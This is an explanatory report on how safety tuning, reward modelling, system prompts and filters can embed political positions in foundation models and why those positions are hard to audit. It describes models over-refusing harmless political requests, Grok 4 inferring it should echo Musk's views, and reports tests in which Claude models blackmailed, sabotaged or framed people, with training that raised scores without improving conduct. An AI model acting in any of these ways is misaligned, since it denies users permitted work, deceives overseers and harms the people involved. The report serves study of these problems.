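# Safety Tuning and Viewpoint Restriction in Foundation Models, and Why Embedded Positions Are Hard to Audit

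## What an embedded position is and where in a system it can sit

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model that learns from broad data and that companies build into many products, such as chatbots, search tools and customer-service systems. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to refuse some requests, handle others with care and answer in a certain manner. *Safety tuning* is the part of this training meant to stop the model from causing or assisting harm. The same techniques can cause *viewpoint restriction*, which is treating a request or an answer worse because of the opinion it expresses rather than its subject or the harm it could do. An *embedded position* is a lasting tendency in the trained model to favour, avoid or discourage a view, whether or not anyone intended it.

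People dispute where safety tuning ends and viewpoint restriction begins. Nearly everyone will call it safety if a model refuses to write a leaflet urging people to burn down an army recruiting office, and viewpoint restriction if it writes leaflets for military conscription but refuses to write them against it. The case is harder if the model refuses only when a leaflet attacks a government that jails its critics, because whoever hands it out could be arrested. The refusal is meant to prevent harm, but it also shields the harshest governments from criticism.

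Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models behave as intended can also be used for censorship. They acknowledge that many cases are ambiguous because societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. They reserve the word "misuse" for restrictions that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users, a definition that still leaves much open to dispute. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American Llama 3.1 both refuse political content with negligible malicious intent, though what counts as negligible is a matter of judgment.

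### One request, several layers

In an invented example, a user in Australia opens a writing app and asks for a one-page leaflet against the Thai government's policy of military conscription. The *developer* made the foundation model, and the *deployer*, here a small software company, built it into the app. An *overseer* is a regulator, court, auditor or public buyer responsible for checking a model or its use. The overseer takes no part in the exchange but may later have to work out why the app responded as it did.

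A model's response depends first on its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of documents. Developers filter that collection beforehand to remove duplicates, personal data and adult pages, and Ball and Hackemann point out that the same filters can also remove a historical event or a school of opinion. They call changes at this stage "fundamental", because a model cannot reproduce information missing from its pretraining data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. If most of what our model learned about Thai conscription came from ministry announcements, the leaflet might lack detail or borrow the ministry's phrasing, even if the system contained no rule against criticism.

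*Post-training* covers everything after that. The developer trains the model on example answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. The scores often come from a reward model, itself trained on human or AI judgments. Sometimes a written model specification sets the aims. If the examples or the scores favoured declining political persuasion, the user gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its Claude models since early 2024, and one of them rules out rhetoric that could be "used for political ads or propaganda". Read literally, that covers our leaflet, but in practice the trait seems to discourage such rhetoric more than forbid it. In Anthropic's own tests, which included requests for persuasive essays on American politics, two Claude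 models refused only 3 and 5 per cent of prompts.

Post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Those weights were not neutral before post-training, since pretraining text carries the norms and gaps of whoever wrote it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats it as an error to picture post-training as a filter added to a neutral core.

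The next location is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. The software company might have written there that the app is for marketing copy and should avoid politics, in which case a branding decision causes the refusal. Model developers also write system prompts for their own chat products. Under the one in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude can discuss virtually any topic factually but should avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. A plain leaflet about conscription should therefore be allowed, but one with a comic verse about the prime minister might not be.

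A system prompt can also tilt an answer without blocking it. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a recent hire and said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

*Filters* are separate programs, often small models or keyword lists, that check incoming requests or outgoing answers. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, the model Qwen3 Max returned bare server errors to sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model.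 A user who asked for a leaflet could see a half-written draft disappear, or get an error message that looks like a connection problem.

The last layer is the *usage policy*, a contract that sets out what customers may do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that 9 prohibited some kind of political content. Klyman distinguishes these policies, which bind people, from rules about the model's own behaviour. Developers enforce them by limiting or closing accounts, possibly long after a customer has published the model's output. Usage policies still affect the earlier layers, because developers often filter their data and train refusals to match them.

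The same disappointing reply could have started in any of these places. An experiment in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) kept some of them constant. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten commercial models requests much like ours, for protest flyers or satirical limericks aimed at leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Every request carried the same short system prompt, which told the model to follow the user's instructions exactly, and the researchers turned off the cloud companies' optional filters. They wrote in English and connected from Australia. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about places that tolerate criticism of the authorities and 34 per cent of requests about places that punish it, including Thailand.

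With the prompt fixed and those filters off, that gap most likely comes from the weights. The Board does not name a cause, but says that training data, the interaction between several tuning methods, or deliberate restriction could each have contributed.

### How a position shows

A *refusal* declines all or part of a request, and it is the easiest sign to count. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort refusals by form to infer their origin. They attribute error messages and denials repeated word for word to filters, and refusals worded differently each time to the model's training. This is a sensible working assumption, though they do not prove it. The explanation given in a refusal is a less reliable clue. The Board's researchers received one refusal on the grounds that the model did not produce material attacking specific world leaders,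 although it had already produced such material about Donald Trump and King Charles.

An answer can also take a *stance*, meaning a side on a disputed question. The app might write the leaflet and add a paragraph on why Thailand needs a conscript army. A user can at least see the added paragraph and delete it.

Framing and omission are harder to catch because they convey a stance without declaring it. The leaflet might explain at length who can claim an exemption and never mention how the army treats its recruits. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that a Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship in China, left out the blocking system called the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's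 model seldom refused outright, but its final answer left out critical language that had appeared in its intermediate reasoning.

Measuring omissions requires some idea of what an answer should have included. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and counted a point as omitted when most other models mentioned it. This method is practical, but it cannot detect points that nearly all models leave out. They also found that each model tended either to refuse or to omit information, and rarely did both, so an auditor who counts only refusals will pass some models that need closer review because of what they omit.

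Critics differ in which of these signs worry them. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board's findings on refusal alongside a proposal that the US Federal Trade Commission published in the same month. The Commission was concerned about stance and framing, specifically that companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions.

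### Intended, side-effect and inherited positions

Some embedded positions are intentional. Anthropic's traits, for example, are an openly stated position in favour of even-handedness. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Pan and Xu think Chinese developers probably restrict political answers to comply.

Other positions arise as a side effect of a rule about something else. In July 2025, Grok 4 was found to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. According to xAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, nobody had told it to do this, and the model inferred when asked for an opinion that it should match the company's views. The refusal of our leaflet could have a similar cause. Many developers forbid users to break local law, and a model trained to respect that rule might extend it to an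 Australian's leaflet about Thailand. This is a guess, but it would fit the Board's figures without anyone having set out to protect the Thai government.

*Inherited* positions come from the training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of a widely used open dataset and found that 1.64 per cent of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents naming political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so blocking official domains would have missed most of them.

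To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers gave a small American model extra pretraining on different kinds of Chinese documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The experiment shows that pretraining on such text can slant a model's answers, but not how much of any commercial model's slant comes from it, because the training data of those models is secret.

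A position can have more than one of these origins. Pan and Xu tried to separate two of them by putting 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. The models refused more often when the question was in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which narrowed on less sensitive topics. If inherited text alone explained the refusals, they should have depended mainly on the language of the question. Pan and Xu conclude that training text cannot account for all of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, but they warn that their comparison does not establish regulation as the cause. Noels and colleagues say that intent is often impossible to assess from outside.

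### Who can see what

The developer sees the most, including the training data, the scoring, the weights, and its own prompts and filters. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* observed in early 2024 that often only the makers know which values they are trying to embed and how far they have succeeded. This may overstate what developers know. A developer knows what it tried to embed, but the Grok 4 episode suggests that it can learn what else the model contains at the same time as everyone else.

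The deployer can read its own system prompt, the developer's published documents and its product's answers. If it rents the model over the internet, as our software company probably does, the weights stay on someone else's machines. The user normally sees only the answer. A few system prompts are public. Willison calls Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, although xAI has also posted Grok's.

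Overseers have roughly the same access as the deployer, plus whatever the law lets them demand. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act obliges developers to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on their models. From these policies an overseer can learn what customers may not do, but little about which views the model favours. Lin writes that outsiders cannot separate the effects of a closed model's weights from those of its filters.

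### Why the weights are different from a written rule

A rule in a system prompt is a sentence that someone can leak, quote, object to and delete, which is roughly what happened to Grok's line about Musk and Trump. A position in the weights is spread over billions of numbers that also produce grammar and arithmetic, so people can't read it as text and learn of it from its effects. When Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's opinions came out, xAI could change the prompt within days, but the new prompt contained the line "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

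A position in the weights can also affect every product that uses the model. The Oversight Board gives the example of one foundation model running its maker's chatbot, a bank's customer-service tool, a coding assistant and an independent creative-writing app. A reluctance to criticise certain governments, such as Thailand's, may surface in all of them, including products whose makers never considered the issue. The position can pass into other models too. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites this work as evidence that the political refusals carry over.

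The deployer has no setting that turns off an embedded position. A system prompt gives some control, and Anthropic says business customers can configure Claude to reflect their own values within its usage policy. But when the Board prompted every model to follow instructions exactly, a third of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions still failed.

Going further requires retraining the model, which requires its weights. DeepSeek published the weights for R1, and Lin describes how independent groups used them to train or edit away many of the political refusals while keeping most of the model's ability. Ball and Hackemann accordingly rate post-training changes as "persistent" but shallower than changes made in pretraining. A company with the weights, some money and a few specialists can therefore correct an embedded position. Our software company, which rents its model by the request,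 can only write a firmer prompt or change supplier.

A deployer who changes supplier, or even version, needs to test the model again. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that what passes for one model can apply different policies depending on whether it is downloaded or rented, whether it is used in English or Chinese, and which generation it is. It also found that open refusal in an older version gave way to quiet steering in a newer one. If a deployer tried the leaflet once, in English, on last year's version, the result shows only how that version behaves in English.

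## How post-training writes value choices into the weights

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not yet answer requests. If a user asks it for a leaflet against Thai conscription, it might write one, or it might write a news report about a student arrested for handing one out. Post-training turns the model into an assistant by making some continuations more likely than others, and at every step someone decides which ones to favor.

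### Example answers

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example answers. The people who write these answers follow guidelines that describe a good answer. Suppose the guidelines ask for help that stays balanced on politics. One writer drafts our leaflet as ordered, another adds a paragraph with the defence ministry's case, and a third politely declines. All three readings of the guidelines are reasonable, and the model will mostly learn the most common one. The choice of requests also matters. If the examples include many questions about American gun control but none about Asian armies, the model has to extrapolate when it is asked about those armies.

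Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether models reproduce the mix of opinions in their training examples. They used American survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one party rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three small open models on each. They did the same for pairs of groups that differed in education or religion. On questions the training had covered, the models favoured the larger side more than their training sets did, so a set with 70 per cent Democratic answers produced a model that sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time.

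Fine-tuning alone caused this effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed unrelated tasks in with the opinions. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. The mix of opinions in their answers then nearly matched the mix in the training data, so the effect may be weaker in products whose models reason by default.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Good examples are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the developer has the model produce pairs of answers and asks judges to choose. In our example, answer A is the leaflet with the ministry's case added, and answer B is the leaflet as the user requested it. Sixty of 100 judges prefer A. With judges from another country, or different instructions for the same judges, the majority might have preferred B.

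A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states in this form:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the best fit puts the probability at 0.6, so the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

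The formula also assumes something about why judges disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula belongs to a family of models in which every answer has a hidden value and each observed choice reflects that value plus random noise. These models usually assume that all judges share one scale of values, so the 40 votes for B are treated as random deviations from a common opinion. The votes would look identical if all 100 judges were nearly indifferent, or if 60 firmly wanted balance and 40 firmly wanted the leaflet they had asked for.

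Pooling votes this way makes sense for an arithmetic problem, because there is one right answer and the majority is a good guide to it even when some judges make mistakes. Much of what developers ask judges about is closer to arithmetic than to a contested question like conscription, which is a fair defence of the method. But the reward model receives both kinds of question in the same format.

### How hard the training pushes

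Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards answers with high rewards. If nothing held it back, the model would drift towards anything the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the training aims to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

Here x is a request and y is an answer that the new model gives to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved: it is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. The developer chooses β. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets the reward dominate. (Papers differ on the letter. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* β is a "tilt strength", so a larger value means a harder push.)

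At the best possible balance between reward and penalty, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That holds only if r(x, y) − β ln(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) simply makes the probabilities add up to 1.

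Now take the two leaflets. Z cancels when we divide the formula for A by the formula for B, so the new odds of A are the starting odds times exp(0.405/β). Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either. At β = 1 the new odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model writes A 60 per cent of the time, exactly the judges' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes A about 98 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other majorities gives these shares:

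| Judges who prefer A | Model gives A at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A modest majority among the judges can become near-uniformity in the model's answers, even if nobody wanted to silence the minority. Someone may have chosen the penalty weight β because it improved the model's code. With no penalty, the top-scoring answer gets all the probability, however narrow its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this outcome "preference collapse", a term from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, and says it does the most harm to groups with little representation in the preference data.

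The example is idealised. It allows only two answers, assumes that the reward model matches the votes perfectly and that training reaches the optimum, and starts from even odds. If the starting model instead writes the balanced leaflet only one time in ten, training raises that to 14 per cent at β = 1 and to about 86 per cent at β = 0.1. The lower β is, the less the starting model's habits affect the result. However, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies by that probability.

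Real training also stops short of the optimum, and the algorithm affects where it stops. Liu and colleagues compared two popular algorithms. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model write several answers to one request and learns from the differences in their rewards. The models exaggerated the majority view least when training ended with GRPO, and strongly when it ended with DPO or consisted of fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from once most of the sampled answers agree, because their rewards hardly differ. The sequence of algorithms made more difference than the choice of model or of groups to compare, though few engineers would see it as a political decision.

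### What pluralistic methods would change

Some researchers want training to preserve this kind of disagreement, an aim they call *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms it could take. A model could cover the range of reasonable views in one answer, adopt a particular view when the user asks for it, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

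These three approaches give different results for the leaflet. A model that matches the population writes A 60 per cent of the time, but a user who asks once still gets one version, chosen at random. Covering the range in one answer is roughly what A already does, so that approach lets the 60 per cent who prefer A decide. A model that follows the user's choice writes B for this user, who asked for B. That seems the best fit for a writing tool, but it is a worse fit for a factual question, where a user could ask for a falsehood.

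Methods that drop the Bradley–Terry formula and its single scale can still exclude minority views. *Nash learning from human feedback*, the subject of the paper on extragradient optimisation, searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. But if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and there is no drift penalty, that mix is A every time. To include the view of the other 40%, a developer has to decide that it should appear in the output, and then decide whose disagreements qualify. Even a pluralistic method needs someone to decide which population to match and which views are reasonable.

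### Training from a written specification

Human judges are slow and inconsistent, so developers increasingly write down what they want in a *model specification* and have AI models apply it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built one set of training examples this way. A Claude model invents a situation in which a user needs advice on a hard ethical problem, revises it, and writes an answer. Claude then rereads the exchange beside the relevant section of Anthropic's specification, which the company calls a constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit. The rewritten answers become fine-tuning data. Most of the reduction in misconduct came from the rewriting. After training, the rate of misconduct on Anthropic's tests was about 1 per cent with the rewriting and 19 per cent without it.

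AI models can also replace the human judges. An AI compares answers A and B against the specification and picks one, and its picks train the reward model. The formulas stay the same, but the value choices now depend on the people who write the specification and on how the AI interprets words such as "balanced". Disagreement may also shrink. Where people would have split 60 to 40 in favor of A, an AI judge that reads the rule the same way every time could prefer A in 97 of 100 comparisons, which would remove most of the minority view from the reward model's training data.

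Few people draft these documents. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and lets developers and users direct the model within it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier version, but acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

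A specification describes the behaviour a developer wants, but the trained weights may not fully produce it. When OpenAI revised its Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully follow the new text and it was exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure this gap. It ran 16 models through 2,360 prompts drawn from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google specifications, and had AI judges score the answers for compliance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent and did worse on the rule against political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Those models are now old. The method also has a lasting weakness, because an AI judge may misread a rule in the same way as the model it is grading.

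### What the specifications say about politics

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that, on political and social topics, Claude should by default be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Like most professionals who deal with the public, it should not volunteer political opinions, and it should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. If asked, it should give the best case for "most viewpoints", and where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can change these defaults within limits.

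OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values at the centre of its current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The 2025 version dealt with politics more directly. Its headings, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told the model to assume an objective point of view, to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, to treat no topic as off limits within the Spec's general bounds, and not to facilitate "the targeted manipulation of political views". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier provisions are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, even if their wording has changed.

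Both companies want an assistant that will argue for a side, but only when asked, and either text would probably allow our leaflet. Anthropic's "most viewpoints" excludes some views without naming them, while OpenAI's "any point" sounds wider but is still limited by the Spec's bounds. The rule against targeted manipulation might apply if the user wanted twenty versions of the leaflet, each tailored to the anxieties of a different group of voters.

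Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in who can change the defaults. Anthropic's passage on politics mentions operators. OpenAI put its instructions on objectivity and the opinion spectrum at what it calls user level, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can explicitly override principles at that level. Someone who wants a partisan answer may therefore get one from an OpenAI model by asking for it.

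At a deeper level, Mowshowitz writes, OpenAI's text consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's relies on character and judgment. Askell and Carlsmith admit that rules are easier to check from outside, but they chose judgment because rules fail in cases that nobody foresaw. In a political dispute, an overseer can test whether a model broke a rule against volunteering opinions, but it is much harder to show that the model was unfair.

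The companies also justify their restraint differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the chain of command, which ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, as an alternative to having the model act on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Askell and Carlsmith, writing about ethics in general, concede that their aims are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". That seems right, and it would apply to OpenAI's text as well. Even-handedness is itself a position, and someone who thinks one side of a dispute deserves no hearing will reject it. Applying either text also requires a judgment about which questions are settled. A model can take a side while following its instructions, by treating a question as open when the evidence has settled it, or as settled when people still reasonably disagree.

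### Where political slant comes from

Researchers have argued for several years about whether a model's slant comes mostly from pretraining text or from post-training. If it comes mostly from pretraining, a new specification may do little to change it. If it comes from post-training, the developer can change it fairly easily and bears more of the responsibility for it.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence about how post-training affects the opinions models express. It compared nine models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Models with only pretraining were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that had also learned from human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and one of them expressed more than 99 per cent approval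 of Joe Biden, much like the near-uniformity in the table above. The researchers noticed that the new profile resembled OpenAI's published description of its judges. Those models are long retired, and the resemblance does not prove that the judges shaped the models' opinions, but the study gave later researchers a question to test and a set of survey items, which Liu and colleagues also used.

A second possibility is that the slant is a side effect of training for something developers want, such as truthfulness. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets of everyday and scientific facts, and then had them score matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The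 gap was clearest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and it was wider in larger models.

The facts on some of these topics may happen to favour the left, which would make a truthful model look biased to people on the right. But many of the statements concerned policy, which facts alone cannot settle, and the lean varied a good deal by topic. Pretraining text may also pair a factual, academic style with left-leaning opinion, so that rewarding the style also rewards the opinion. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, but it weakens the assumption that a slanted reward model must have had slanted judges.

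*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven families of open-weight models before and after post-training, using questions that set countries against one another. The pretrained versions were often much more neutral. At six of the seven laboratories, post-training moved answers in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region, and the language of the prompt could amplify the effect. This fits what Pan and Xu found about Chinese models, whose refusals depended more on who made the model than on the language of the question.

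The study's title goes further than its evidence. A before-and-after comparison shows at which stage the answers changed, but post-training combines guidelines, judges, example answers (often written by other models), and attempts to comply with the law. The comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change, or whether anyone intended it. Neutrality in a pretrained model is also hard to interpret, because the model has absorbed text from many sides and may give inconsistent answers that average out near the middle. Liu and colleagues always began with fine-tuning, partly because a model needs some training before it will reliably answer a survey question with an option number.

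Pretraining can also shape the reward model used in post-training, because developers build reward models by adapting existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, then used tools from the psychology of language to identify the values expressed by the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The two families favoured different values. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data in the same amounts, and they could trace the differences to word probabilities in the pretrained models. Two companies could therefore use the same human preference data and still reward different things if they started from different pretrained models.

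These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. In the formula for the optimum, pretraining affects the starting probabilities and, through the reward model, part of the reward. Post-training determines the rest of the reward and how strongly the reward shifts those probabilities. Waight and colleagues showed that extra pretraining on state-scripted news can slant a small model's answers even without a reward model. On the present evidence, post-training explains most of the difference between a finished model and its pretrained version on geopolitical questions. It is still unclear how much of the final slant would remain if the same company had pretrained on different text.

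### Why the effect of training is hard to predict

Developers train a model on a limited set of cases and hope that it generalizes to the rest. Askell and Carlsmith worry that it will generalize too broadly. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, they write, Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other conversations. Safety training could lead a model to refuse harmless political requests in much the same way.

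Kutasov and colleagues measured both wide and narrow transfer. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well cut the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training directly on such cases risked improving the test score without improving conduct in general, and broader audits found less benefit.

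Less direct training did better. In one dataset, the model advised users who faced dilemmas but never faced one itself. Training on this dataset matched the best results of direct training with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it helped more on the broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model which learns reasons generalises better than one which only sees correct behaviour, though they say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

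A model can do well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas close to those in one such test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail there. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. The methods that did transfer to such situations targeted misconduct such as blackmail and sabotage, so their success doesn't show that they would make a model fair about conscription.

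The same researchers also found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model can evidently learn what its character is supposed to think without fully adopting those views. Training a model to be even-handed about American abortion law might also make it even-handed about Thailand, or it might affect only how the model handles American abortion law.

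Liu and colleagues found that models trained on one set of political survey questions also shifted on questions the training had not covered, though by less. This shift levelled off once the training set was strongly one-sided. Smaller models that learned from the slanted ones picked up the slant, even from exercises with no political content.

Undoing a slant was unpredictable too. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set brought every model back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on the same set left models close to where they started. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of opinions could restore the balance.

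Models with similar answers could also differ in how easily those answers changed. Liu and colleagues gave models that had been trained to favour Democratic answers an added instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage of training switched to the Republican answer on 39 per cent of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models that had first learned to favour Republican answers switched on just 2 per cent. But when the researchers scaled back the last round of training in the weights, the models that had first favoured Republican answers gave the Republican answer on 59 per cent of such questions, compared with 13 per cent for the initially neutral models.

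## How safety refusals come to block political speech

A pretrained model rarely refuses a request, because requests are rarely followed by refusals in the text it was trained on. Developers teach refusal in post-training, mostly using examples that have little to do with politics, such as requests for help breaking into an office or writing malicious code. That training can still lead the model to refuse when a user in Australia asks for a leaflet against Thai conscription.

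### Learning to refuse

The simplest method is fine-tuning on labelled examples. A developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, and adds harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective in roughly this form:

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

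The loss measures how improbable the example answers are under the model, and training lowers it. At α = 1 the model learns only from refusals, while a smaller α gives more weight to the helpful answers. The formula doesn't identify which part of a request makes it harmful, so the model has to infer this from the request and the refusal. Some examples also give a reason for refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates that reason from the refusal statement to study what causes mistaken refusals.

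Reinforcement learning adds penalties for harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer loses 10. If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering it earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p points on average, so refusing scores better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With a penalty of only 1 point, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A developer who fears harmful answers more than unhelpful ones will end up with a low threshold. This makes sense for poison recipes, but with the 9 per cent threshold a model could refuse as many as ten harmless requests for political leaflets to avoid one that might cause trouble.

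Different kinds of refusal may also share an internal signal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* cites a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues whose title gives its finding: *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*. A direction is a pattern in the model's internal activity that can be stronger or weaker. If requests for malware and for stolen documents both strengthen the same pattern, a harmless request that also strengthens it could be refused. This doesn't mean that every political refusal uses this pattern.

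### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of its wording is innocent, including "can you help me" and "create a video". Training links the whole request to a refusal, so the innocent phrases can become what the researchers call *refusal triggers*.

One experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. A request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about opening one legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused only 4 per cent of these rewrites before fine-tuning, but all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried four-fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71 per cent. That rate fell to 45 per cent with looser rewrites, which dropped details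 such as the cabinet.

The models' internal activity showed a similar pattern. When Xue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Llama 2 a separate set of harmless requests, the ones it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. The choice of harmless training examples also mattered. The Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of school maths problems when trained with about 22,000 general examples, but 1 per cent when trained with just 248 that resembled the harmful requests. These are small models with fairly crude training, and a keyword search counted the refusals, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial products. The results do show how refusals can spread to requests that share only wording or subject with the harmful ones.

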